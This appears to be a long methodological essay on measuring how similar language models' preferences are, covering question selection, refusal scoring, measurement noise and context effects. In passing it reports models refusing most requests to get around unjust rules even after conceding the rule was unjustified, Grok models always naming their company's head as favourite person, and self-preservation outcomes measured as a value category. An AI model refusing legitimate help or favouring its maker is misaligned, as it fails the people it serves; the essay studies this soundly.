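A demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI put ethical and political questions to 20 models. In The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, a reporter asked the models ten times for their favourite person from a list of Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, the head of the company that made them, while the older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi. Choosing Gandhi makes most of the models look alike, but it doesn't show how they would rank the four executives.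 Without him on the list, the models might disagree much more.

The dashboard's files contain a score for every entity and the result of every pair, so researchers can test Parikh's description. The most informative analysis would correlate the models' scores separately for each question, then do the same within narrower groups such as politicians. A list of the largest differences in rank would show whether particular models rank some entities unusually high. The dashboard also ranks sports and Pokémon, where agreement would be harder to attribute to ordinary competence than agreement on whether a respected democracy is more trustworthy than a violent dictatorship.

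### Questions chosen because models disagree

Questions that every model answers the same way don't help researchers tell models apart, but dropping them makes the models look less similar than they are in general.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two models' utilities are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation r over a long list. A researcher keeps only the tenth of outcomes on which the two utilities differ most. This selection multiplies the variance of the difference by about 4.39 and leaves the variance of the sum unchanged, so the new correlation is

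r′ = ((1 + r) − 4.39(1 − r)) / ((1 + r) + 4.39(1 − r)).

If a researcher keeps only the tenth of outcomes on which two models disagree most, a correlation of 0.8 between them falls to 0.34, and one of 0.6 falls to −0.05. Models with moderately similar preferences can look unrelated on the selected outcomes. The effect on an average pair is weaker if the researcher selects for disagreement across many models. With a dozen models that all have correlations of 0.6 with one another, keeping the tenth of outcomes on which their preferences vary most lowers the average correlation to about 0.43.

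For their 2025 paper *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang and colleagues built a large set of questions to study how models differ. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, by a researcher who signs as Tim, uses 43,960 of these questions to rank values for several models. Each question gives a model a chance to express two values, and an automatic grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each one. The 3,302 values come from what Claude expresses in real conversations, and include "copyright respect", "dramatic craft" and "self-preservation".

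Tim treated each question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, with a correction for questions worded to favour one value. The value rankings of Claude and Grok were negatively correlated, even though models supposedly rank outcomes almost identically.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the negative correlation. Each value appears only about 27 times on average, but independent errors pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. The fitted values also predicted held-out contests with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude and Grok probably do respond very differently to these questions.

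It is much less clear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-4 have opposed values in general. The questions ask for trade-offs between values and include few equivalents of the asteroid. If Zhang and colleagues also kept questions because the models' answers diverged, part of the negative correlation comes from that selection. A difference in how readily the models comply with risky requests may also account for many of the value labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks copyright respect and political sensitivity very high, while Grok-4 ranks "sexual dominance" and "psychological control" high, and all four could depend partly on compliance. That one difference would then lower the correlation through many labels, much as a shared preference for saving more lives raises it through many outcomes.

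Tim ran a follow-up test that did select for disagreement. Claude Opus 4.5 picked 20 pairs of values on which the fitted rankings predicted large differences between models. In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured narrative restraint over dramatic craft, while Grok-4 favoured dramatic craft, with a difference of 7.10 between its strengths for the two values. Another model then held longer conversations with each of the four models tested and graded which value they expressed more.

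A retest of this kind is useful because the largest apparent disagreements are partly due to chance. The rankings predicted the differences between some pairs of models but not others, and did better where the predicted difference was larger. So at least some of the disagreements carry over to a new format. But we can't estimate how similar the models are overall from 20 pairs picked for disagreement.

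### Ways to make the score depend less on the list

The simplest remedy is to report similarity within each category as well as overall. For models A and B, this would show both the 0.91 overall and the −0.67 within categories. It keeps all the data and lets readers decide which kind of agreement interests them. However, researchers have to define the categories, preferably before they see the results. Smaller categories also give less precise estimates. For a true correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.07 on either side with 500 outcomes and 0.21 with 50, even if the outcomes are independent.

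Another option is to subtract each outcome's average utility across models. This removes what the models share and makes the remaining similarities negative on average. Subtracting the average of models outside the pair being compared avoids the negative bias, but it would still hide a preference that all models share, such as support for a carbon tax that half of people oppose. Subtracting averages is better suited to finding which models are unusually close to each other.

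Parikh's results suggest a less drastic check, looking at what models choose when they avoid the most common answer. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Models still tend to agree on the second choice, so their similarity isn't limited to one obvious answer per category.

Researchers can use human disagreement as an outside standard for which items are contested. If a share p of people choose the first option in a pair, the pair can be given a weight of 4p(1 − p). An even split gets a weight of 1, a 90–10 split gets 0.36, and a 99–1 split gets 0.04. Suppose people split evenly on the six pairs of contested items in the example and 99 to 1 on the other 22 pairs. The weighted agreement between A and B is then 13%, compared with 79% without weights.

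This is probably the best way to measure agreement where people differ, but it requires asking people the same questions. The weights would change with the country and year of the survey, and an even split in people's answers could mean either strong opposing views or general indifference. Some outcomes also have no good human equivalent. For example, a person's answer about receiving ten terabytes of cloud storage may not help much in judging a model's answer.

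Parikh also compares how concentrated the models' and people's answers are. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories with data for both. This comparison accounts for categories such as trees, in which people also have an obvious favourite.

Finally, researchers can resample the outcomes, as they would to test a grouping of models. Parikh resampled whole categories 2,000 times to compute intervals for each model's score. In the eight-outcome example, 93% of resamples contain two to six consensus items. The cosine is typically about 0.74 with two consensus items and 0.97 with six, so reporting 0.91 without an interval overstates the precision.

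Resampling can only draw outcomes already on the list, so a list with no outcomes about religion will still have none after 2,000 draws. If models agree on most of the outcomes listed, the interval around the similarity score can be very narrow even though the score is a poor measure of similarity on contested outcomes.

### Whether consensus items should count

A serious objection to removing or discounting consensus items is that they still reflect values. Preferring less poverty to an asteroid impact is a value, even if almost everyone shares it. A model that preferred the asteroid would be alarming, and a similarity score that excluded the question would miss the most important difference between that model and the others. Likewise, if capable models share an opposition to coercive power, that agreement matters to anyone concerned about AI safety, whether or not most people also share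 it.

The objection is right about what the full list measures. Removing consensus items changes the question from whether models have similar preferences to whether they have similar preferences where informed people differ. Both questions are reasonable, but it is a problem when researchers use a score from the full list to support a claim about the contested items, such as that models have the same politics.

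There is some direct evidence that models agree on contested items. Of the 136 US policy proposals that Zhou and Ackerman used, six of the seven models ranked expanding the death penalty in their bottom three, and five ranked a larger, fully refundable child tax credit in their top three. These policies divide Americans, and the models come from several developers. The published top and bottom three don't show how similarly the models rank the other proposals, but they make it hard to attribute all the similarity to uncontested outcomes, such as those involving asteroids and money.

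Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, reports that models also agree on an even more sensitive subject. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compared 15 groups defined by race, gender and combinations of the two. All three consistently ranked marginalised groups highest and dominant groups lowest. Three small models are weak evidence for a general claim, and the 15 groups share a few underlying attributes, so they provide fewer than 15 independent tests. Still, the models agreed on a question with no obvious consensus answer.

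*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that 20 models from ten providers share similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, and the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. This makes it less likely that models' preferences are similar only for hypothetical world events. But a list of tasks can also include choices that most models would agree on, such as a pleasant task over a tedious one, so the same breakdown by category would be useful there.

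The distinction also affects how to interpret Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' preferences become more similar as exam accuracy rises. Weak models may often misread the options and fail to recognise that an asteroid impact is worse than a government shutdown, so stronger models could become more alike simply by getting these consensus items right. Stronger models could also increasingly share views on contested policies. Mazeika and colleagues fitted separate utilities to 150 policy proposals, so they could recompute the similarity matrix for those alone. If the rise nearly vanished, the original trend would mostly reflect better understanding of obvious choices. If similarity still rose by about as much, that would be much stronger evidence that the models' contested preferences are converging.

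## Refusals, ties and answers left out

Models sometimes decline to choose or give a reply with no readable "A" or "B". The pairs compared can therefore differ from the pairs the researchers wrote. If most of the missing pairs are contested, the rule for handling them can change a similarity score as much as using a different set of outcomes would.

### Four ways to score a missing answer

The simplest rule is to drop refusals. The Center for AI Safety does this for its dashboard, where a refusal counts as a win for neither side and the fit uses only the remaining answers.

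Zhou and Ackerman instead give each option half a vote when they can't parse a reply. This keeps every question in the data but pulls the result towards an even split. Suppose a model gets a question 20 times, refuses ten times, and picks the first option in eight of its ten answers. Dropping the refusals gives the first option 80%, while half votes give it (8 + 5)/20, or 65%. The gap between the two options' Bradley-Terry strengths shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62.

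Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before analysing their writing experiment. Refusing is presumably a model's strongest possible reaction to a prompt that promises to fund something harmful, so the low win rate of the texts written for harmful causes may understate how much those causes changed the models' behaviour.

Another approach is to treat some answers as random without deciding which ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, discard replies they can't parse. They also note that models facing hard ethical choices may say that they are picking at random. They therefore assume that a model flips a coin with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

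P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))).

If α is 0.3, a difference of 3 in strength gives x an 82% chance of winning instead of 95%. The fitting program estimates α from the data, so random answers don't have to shrink the strengths as half votes do. However, α is the same for every pair within an ordering, so the formula can't represent a model that answers at random only on contested items.

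Researchers can also count a refusal as a third answer, or offer a third option from the start. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), for example, lets models choose between two patients or flip a coin.

The remaining option is to ask again. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), many models had given a valid decision on every dilemma after one or two attempts, while others kept failing on some dilemmas after repeated attempts. Many apparent refusals seemed to be formatting errors, and repeating the question is a reasonable way to fix those. When a model really does decline, retrying estimates the same thing as dropping the refusals, which is how often the model picks each option when it picks one. But retrying hides how rarely the model answers. A model that refuses 90% of the time still has an 88% chance of answering at least once in 20 attempts.

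Refusals can also go unrecorded when researchers use output probabilities instead of sampled answers. Suppose a model assigns 98% to the first word of a refusal, 1.5% to "A" and 0.5% to "B". If the researchers rescale the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to one, as Nutter and colleagues do, they get a 75% preference for "A". That figure may show which option the model leans towards, but it doesn't show that the model almost always refuses.

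### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose two models are given the same 100 pairs of options. Both refuse to choose in the same 30, and they pick the same option in 49 of the other 70.

| Treatment of the 30 refused pairs | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 49/70 | 70% |
| Count a shared refusal as a match | (49 + 30)/100 | 79% |
| Score every refusal as a coin flip | (49 + 15)/100 | 64% |

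Half votes give each model a probability of 0.5 on every refused pair, so researchers who compare probabilities find no difference between the models on those 30 pairs. If the models' other choices are all firm, with probabilities of 0 or 1, the mean absolute difference is 21/100, or 0.21, compared with 21/70, or 0.30, if the researchers drop the refusals. Coin flips also give each option a 50% chance, but the two models' flips would differ on half of the refused pairs on average.

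None of these rules shows how the models would have ordered the 30 pairs. If the models had answered, they could have agreed on all 30 or on none, so agreement over the full list could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. Counting shared refusals as matches gives the top of that range.

The rule for scoring shared refusals can also create a trend. Suppose agreement on the answered pairs stays at 70% from one generation of models to the next, but shared refusals rise from 10% to 30% of the list. If shared refusals count as matches, overall agreement rises from 73% to 79%. If they count as coin flips, it falls from 68% to 64%. A researcher could therefore report convergence under the first rule or divergence under the second, even though agreement on the answered pairs hasn't changed.

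The example is simpler than most cases because both models refuse the same pairs. If each model instead refuses 30 of the 100 pairs and they never refuse the same one, only 40 pairs have answers from both. If the models agree on 28 of those 40, agreement is 70% when pairs with a refusal are dropped, but 28% when a refusal counts as a third answer that matches only another refusal.

Dropping every question that any model refused discards more data as researchers add models. If 20 models each refuse a random tenth of the questions, only about 12% of the questions have answers from all 20. Researchers can avoid this loss by comparing each pair of models on the questions both answered, but then every cell of the similarity matrix is based on a different set of questions.

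### Which questions go missing

Refusals seem to cluster, so dropping them could do more harm than if they were scattered at random. Chawla and colleagues describe them as especially common in difficult ethical situations. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports refusal flags on 4.30% of its main trials, overwhelmingly on two veterinary dilemmas out of 20. If every dilemma had the same number of trials, the refusal rate on those two would be around 40%.

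The veterinary refusals depended on the provider, so they may reflect particular companies' content rules more than wide disagreement about the dilemmas. By contrast, 118 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 121 flagged replies discussed the question but declined to put a moral judgment on a numeric scale, and 81 of those concerned two dilemmas about assisted suicide. Dropping flagged replies would therefore remove much of this model's discussion of a clearly contested subject.

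Dropping refused pairs can hide disagreements between models. Suppose models A and B from the eight-outcome example both refuse the six pairs made up of two contested items, which are the only pairs on which they otherwise differ. If we drop those pairs, the models agree on all 22 that remain, and their agreement rises from 79% to 100%.

Leaving out refused pairs can distort fitted utilities less than it distorts pairwise agreement. Model A picks saving the child over the carbon tax 77% of the time and over the rate rise 92% of the time, which implies that A ranks the carbon tax above the rate rise even if it never compares them directly. With enough repeated answers, a Bradley-Terry fit to the 22 remaining pairs would recover both models' original utilities, and their Pearson correlation would still be 0.91. If we instead count each of the six refused pairs as half a vote for each option,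 the fit shrinks the contested utilities to about 30% of their original size and the correlation rises to 0.99.

This indirect inference works only if the models' choices are probabilistic. If A always picked saving the child over both policies, those answers wouldn't show which policy it prefers, and leaving out the direct comparison would lose the order. Missing answers are therefore a bigger problem for studies that ask each question once at temperature 0 than for studies that repeat the question.

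Discarding ties has a similar effect, because ties are also more common on contested questions. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models chose the common-sense answer in clear cases, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, such as telling a white lie. A few large proprietary models had clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases, and agreed with each other. A study that discarded close calls would lose many of the ambiguous scenarios for most models but keep them for the few with clear preferences.

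### What a shared refusal reveals

Two models can refuse the same question because their developers trained them to avoid the same subject. Model A prefers the carbon tax to the rate rise and model B prefers the rate rise, but both might reply that they don't take sides on economic policy. Their matching replies would then reflect a shared rule and would not show how either model ranks the two outcomes.

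Models often refuse for reasons separate from their assessment of a case. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, were imposed by an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with why the rule didn't deserve compliance but still declined to help. These percentages don't apply to choices between outcomes, because the models were asked for help, but they show that a refusal is a poor guide to what a model would say about the merits.

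*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares two directions in a model's internal activity, one associated with refusing and one with making a moral judgment. Their cosine similarity was 0.08 in a Llama model and 0.32 in a Qwen model. Both figures are below the 95th percentile of the study's null comparison (0.51 and 0.42 respectively), although the Qwen result depended on how the researchers standardised the data. The paper cautions that different directions don't prove that refusal ignores moral content. Still, the result makes it risky to infer that two models make the same judgment because they refuse the same request.

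A shared refusal matters if we are comparing how models behave, because someone who asks both A and B about the carbon tax gets the same unhelpful reply. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the models rank outcomes alike.

### A model that always answers "A"

When a choice is hard, some models name the same letter whichever order the options appear in. Averaging over the two orders gives a probability of 0.5, the same value a refusal gets when it is counted as half a vote for each option. A model that always says "A" on a pair also gets the same value as one that always says "B", although their raw answers never match.

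Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment by interpreting a constant letter as indifference. Their evidence is that GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picked the same option in either order when the sum was much larger or smaller. They also find that order effects are rarer in larger models. If so, weak models will have more pairs at 0.5, and part of any difference between weak and strong models will come from how often they give the same letter in both orders.

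The GPT-4o example leaves open whether the model is indifferent or has no settled preference. Mazeika and colleagues mention the second possibility, which they call a preferential gap, when they introduce their framework. Changing the amount slightly is one way to tell the two apart. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it kept answering "A" in both orders at $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000, scoring each comparison as 0.5 would treat the car as equal to three different sums, which the model would presumably rank without difficulty. Such a wide range of amounts could reflect a preferential gap, or a weak preference that the habit of saying "A" overrides. The published example has only three amounts, so it doesn't show how wide the range is.

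Other researchers discard these answers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to score options. It keeps only the judgments that stay the same when the order of the options is reversed, and allows the answer "negligible" when the options barely differ. This is sensible for getting clean scores, but it has the drawback described above for comparing models, because the discarded judgments are mostly close calls.

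An even split can also come from two firm but opposite preferences. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which each answer follows one of several rankings, chosen at random. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They interpret this as evidence that language models hold plural preferences. The factual tasks give reason to doubt this, because the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on questions about which US city has more people, where conflicting values can't be the explanation. In their simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well, but not five.

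### Whether forced answers are preferences

A more basic objection is that a forced answer may not express a preference. People who think a question is misconceived, or who would rather choose neither option, will usually still tick a box if the instructions require it, but their answer may have little to do with what they would do in a real situation. The same could be true of language models, and Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferred outcomes don't lead to better work is consistent with this.

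Fitted utilities predict held-out choices better than they could if models picked arbitrarily, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But a model can answer consistently in a format it would decline to use if given the choice, so it makes sense to let models decline and see whether they do.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, models rarely chose the coin flip, and did so much less often than human respondents. But in *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), where models could say that two values were equally important or that it depends, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers about abstract values were neutral. The difference may come from the questions. A model can compare the details of two particular patients, but a general question about privacy against truthfulness gives it no details to compare, so "it depends" is arguably the correct answer.

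Mahajan and colleagues wanted to know whether models' stated values match the values implied by their choices. They tested 24 models on 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI:

- For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority, using five wordings and both orders, and ranked the values by their share of wins.

- For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. The values behind the chosen action won, the values behind the rejected action lost, and an Elo rating turned the results into a ranking.

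The models had either two options or four, with "equal" and "depends" as the additional ones. Neutral answers did not count towards the rankings. Spearman's ρ measured the correlation between each model's two rankings.

When models had to choose in both the questions about abstract values and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers varied widely between models. It rose markedly when models could give neutral answers about abstract values but not in the dilemmas, going from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

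Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak comparisons and leaving the preferences that models actually hold. This is plausible, and the size of the change for Llama suggests that many of its forced answers about abstract values were close to arbitrary. The later fall is harder to interpret. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly all dilemmas, so their rankings were based on only a few choices. A value's share of wins also depends on which other values it is still compared with. For example, if truthfulness wins its only decisive comparison, it ranks above a value that won 14 out of 15.

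The study also tested whether the match between stated and revealed rankings improves with capability, using the 16 models with scores on Epoch's capabilities index. The rank correlation between capability and this match was −0.2 with forced choices throughout, 0.58 with neutral answers allowed only for abstract values, and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed everywhere. Only the 0.58 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the corresponding Pearson correlation was not (p = 0.11). These figures concern each model's agreement with itself rather than convergence between models, but they are a good reason to check whether a trend with capability holds when the rule for neutral answers changes.

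### What a study should publish

Studies should report refusal rates by model and by item, since an average of 4% can hide the loss of all the answers on one subject. They should also separate real refusals from unreadable replies and from answers that flip when the order of the options is reversed. The AI Values Dashboard's files label both flips and refusals as a "tie", although the fit counts a flip as one win for each side and a refusal as nothing for either. The files also list a winner for each order, which may let other researchers tell flips from refusals.

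The overlap between two models' refusals is also important and should have its own line in the results. If the models each refuse 30 of 100 pairs independently, they will have about nine refusals in common. An overlap of 30 would suggest a common rule or a common source of training data.

For pairwise agreement, a reader can compute the score under any of the rules from four counts for each two models: pairs on which they agree, pairs on which they disagree, pairs that only one refused, and pairs that both refused. In the example with 100 pairs, these counts are 49, 21, 0 and 30. Fitted utilities require more work, because the researchers have to refit them with refusals dropped and again with half votes, then report the similarity for each. If the two scores are close, the refusals don't matter much. If they are as far apart as 0.91 and 0.99 on the same answers, most of the remaining disagreement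 between the models is on the questions they refused.

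## Measurement noise and the similarity of a model to itself

If researchers independently measure a model's preferences twice and fit utilities each time, the two sets of utilities won't match exactly. The correlation between them is the measurement's reliability, and it limits how similar the model can look to any other. Noise makes models look more different than they are. If weak models choose less consistently than strong ones, similarity scores can rise with capability even when the models' underlying preferences are no more alike.

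### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each fitted utility is the sum of a stable part, which every repetition would reproduce, and an error that changes each time. If the errors in two models are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing on average to the covariance between the models. But they do add to each model's variance, which is in the denominator of the Pearson correlation. The reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, so

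observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. The next table applies it to two models whose stable parts correlate at 0.8.

| Reliability of both models | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |

Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8, and reliability rises from 0.3 for the weakest models to 0.95 for the strongest. The observed correlation will be 0.24 between two of the weakest models, 0.43 between one of the weakest and one of the strongest, and 0.76 between two of the strongest. A matrix sorted by exam accuracy would then show the pattern that Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence, even though no model's preferences had moved towards another's.

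Mazeika and colleagues found that as exam accuracy rises, models choose more decisively, their choices form fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. They interpret these trends as coherent values emerging with scale. The same trends also suggest that small models' utility vectors are less reliable, which would lower those models' similarity scores.

However, ordinary sampling error is probably too small to explain much of the rise. Each outcome in their main experiment appears in about 36 pairs with 20 answers each, or about 720 answers. For a model that is close to indifferent, a Bradley-Terry fit to that many answers gives each strength a standard error of about 0.075. A model with an average confidence of 62%, barely above what coin flips would give, needs strengths with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Its reliability would be 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.075²), or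 0.94, which lowers correlations very little.

This estimate assumes that a model's answers depend only on its utilities and chance. A weak model's answers could also depend on the wording of the question or a quirk of a particular pair, and repeating the same questions would reproduce those effects. Reliability therefore depends on what changes between the two measurements. A model could have a reliability of 0.94 when researchers repeat the same prompts, but 0.5 when they reword them.

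### Correcting for unreliable utilities

Researchers can estimate reliability by dividing the pairs of outcomes into two random halves, fitting utilities to each half, and correlating the two vectors. Each half has only half the data, so this correlation r understates the reliability of the full fit. The usual adjustment, the Spearman-Brown formula, is

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

A correlation of 0.6 between halves, for example, implies a reliability of 0.75. If a second model has a reliability of 0.9 and the observed correlation between the models is 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√(0.75 × 0.9), or 0.73.

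Splitting the data in half by pair is better than splitting the repeated answers to each pair, because a quirk that affects one pair would otherwise appear in both halves and look like a stable preference. If the pairs are chosen adaptively, the halves still aren't fully independent, because later pairs depend on a fit to the earlier answers. Two complete runs that start from different random pairs avoid this problem, but require twice as many answers.

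When reliability is low, the correction is too unstable to show whether two weak models are moderately similar or almost identical. If both models have a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.8 after correction. But with 500 outcomes, the 95% interval around 0.24 runs from about 0.16 to 0.32, and dividing by 0.3 widens it to between 0.52 and 1.07, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. This interval also ignores the uncertainty in the reliabilities. If they are really 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.96.

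Correction can also make things worse when the two models' errors are related. If both models misread a prompt in the same way, their errors add to the observed correlation:

observed = true × √(rel_A × rel_B) + error correlation × √((1 − rel_A)(1 − rel_B)).

Suppose the true correlation between the preferences of models A and B is 0.2. Both reliabilities, measured by rewording the prompt, are 0.5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6 because the models respond alike to each wording. The observed correlation is then 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and correcting for noise by dividing by 0.5 raises it to 0.8, four times the true value. Measuring A with one wording and B with another can fix this. If the models' reactions to different wordings are unrelated, the observed correlation is 0.1, and the correction gives the true value of 0.2.

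Measurements of how often two models will give a user the same answer shouldn't be corrected for inconsistency, because inconsistency is part of how a weak model behaves, and correcting for it describes a model that doesn't exist. But the claim that models' values converge is about what they tend to prefer, so the correction is appropriate there. If the rise in similarity disappears after correction, the finding is that stronger models are more consistent, which Mazeika and colleagues had already reported separately.

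### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested the stability of the utilities of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They varied five features of the questions:

- the language, using English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the phrasing, such as asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer"
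- the labels on the options, such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue instead of A and B
- the preceding text, which in some runs was a long software problem with code.

They correlated the utility vectors from the different versions and report strong agreement for both models on all five. In the test with software problems, they also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten checkpoints while revealing more of the text. GPT-4o-mini's utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per checkpoint, the steepest amounts to a total change of roughly 0.6, a tenth of the utilities' range of −3 to 3. That change is small for one outcome, but enough to reorder outcomes with similar utilities.

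These tests check whether two wordings match better than random utilities would. Two random vectors of 500 numbers rarely have a correlation above 0.09, so even a poor match would pass. A more demanding baseline is the correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the same wording. If GPT-4o's utilities in Korean are no closer to its utilities in English than GPT-4o-mini's English utilities are, the utilities don't distinguish the two models.

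The tests also leave out the weakest models, which matter most for the convergence trend. Both GPT-4o models tested are far more capable than the smallest models in the similarity matrix, such as Qwen2.5 0.5B. We would expect high stability in the strong models whether or not noise in the weak ones creates the trend.

All these changes keep the meaning of the question roughly the same. A model's answers can change much more if the wording affects how it interprets the question. The original prompt might ask whether a model prefers a world in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims are saved, without specifying what happens to the other group. A reader of *Utility Engineering* reran its released code on GPT-4o and added the other group's fate to each option, so that saving the 600 Christians also meant that the 500 Muslims died.

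| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Among the groups the reader reported, GPT-4o still ranked Muslims above atheists and atheists above Christians, and Nigerians above Japanese and Japanese above Americans. A rank correlation over those groups would be 1, even though the exchange rates fell by about three quarters.

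Exchange rates are so sensitive partly because they depend exponentially on the utilities. The rate is e^(Δ/a), where Δ is the gap between the two groups' utility curves and a is their slope, so the change from 5.9 to 1.4 means that Δ/a fell from 1.77 to 0.34. Results also differ between runs that use the original wording. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly 10 Christian lives per atheist life and 10 American lives per Japanese life, while the rerun found 5.9 and 6.2. The rerun read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling answers, which may account for some of the difference.

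The original wording is defensible, since the two versions describe different states of the world and their utilities needn't match. Learning that someone has survived an illness is different from choosing who survives. But the original numbers then describe only how GPT-4o compares two pieces of news, while people who read that one life is "worth" ten others will usually imagine a choice between them. The rerun is also a single informal test of one wording, so the 1.4 isn't necessarily closer to a correct value than the 5.9.

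### The same model in five contexts

People rarely ask a chatbot which of two world events it prefers, but it makes choices when they ask it to write something. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences stay the same when the task changes, using over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

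Each model made the same choices in five contexts. Four were writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. In the fifth, neutral context, the model saw only the question. The prompts for the writing tasks named the task in a line before the options and ended with an instruction to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before it picked A or B.

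To estimate the utilities, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes in six categories and asked about every pair 20 times in each context, instead of selecting pairs adaptively. They fitted a Thurstonian model for each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

Over all 50 outcomes, the rankings from two contexts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. Much of this agreement comes from differences between categories, such as saving lives ranking above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. The correlations within categories are lower.

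| Category | Average over all pairs of contexts | Least similar pair, averaged over models | Lowest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agency | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 (Llama 8B) |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 (Qwen and Mistral) |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 (Claude) |
| Self-preservation | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 (Mistral) |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 (Claude) |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.42 (Qwen) |

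The human-life category varies the region in which a death is averted or a year of life is added, so a low correlation there means the model changes whom it favours. Preferences about world events are steadier, probably because the events include extremes such as nuclear war. Claude's correlation for money is 0.60 because it gave debts higher utilities in the Reddit context than elsewhere.

Some of the lowest figures come from very short lists. The self-preservation list has only four outcomes, so low figures are expected there, since swapping two neighbours is enough to lower Spearman's ρ from 1 to 0.8. Mistral's 0.40 may therefore reflect a few outcomes that the model values almost equally. Trhlik and colleagues also tested outcomes individually and found that, averaged over models, about 61% changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, after correcting for the number of tests.

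By that kind of test, Claude was the most sensitive to context and Llama 8B the least. A third of Claude's comparisons changed significantly, against 12% of Llama's. Yet the average change in rank was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Fewer of Llama's changes were significant probably because its choices are noisier, which makes changes harder to distinguish from chance. Counting significant results can therefore make the less reliable model look more stable.

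Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across contexts than rankings did. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result across pairs averaged 2.47 over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. The utility of "no change" was set to zero, so these ratios don't depend on the arbitrary offset and scale of each fit.

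The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, whereas any two contexts typically differ by a factor of 1.55. Even five fits to the same context would differ a little by chance, so refitting within one context would show how much of the 2.47 is due to chance. The largest shifts are also hard to interpret, because a ratio becomes very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The figures for money and human life are more informative because the denominator was always $1 million or $100 million. For these figures, the largest exchange rate was typically 1.89 times the smallest.

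A second experiment, on 15 countries, did include controls for noise. The models compared pairs of countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 (5%) for changing the temperature. The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce at a 5% significance threshold. Context had a larger effect than paraphrasing or temperature, the small changes that stability checks usually cover.

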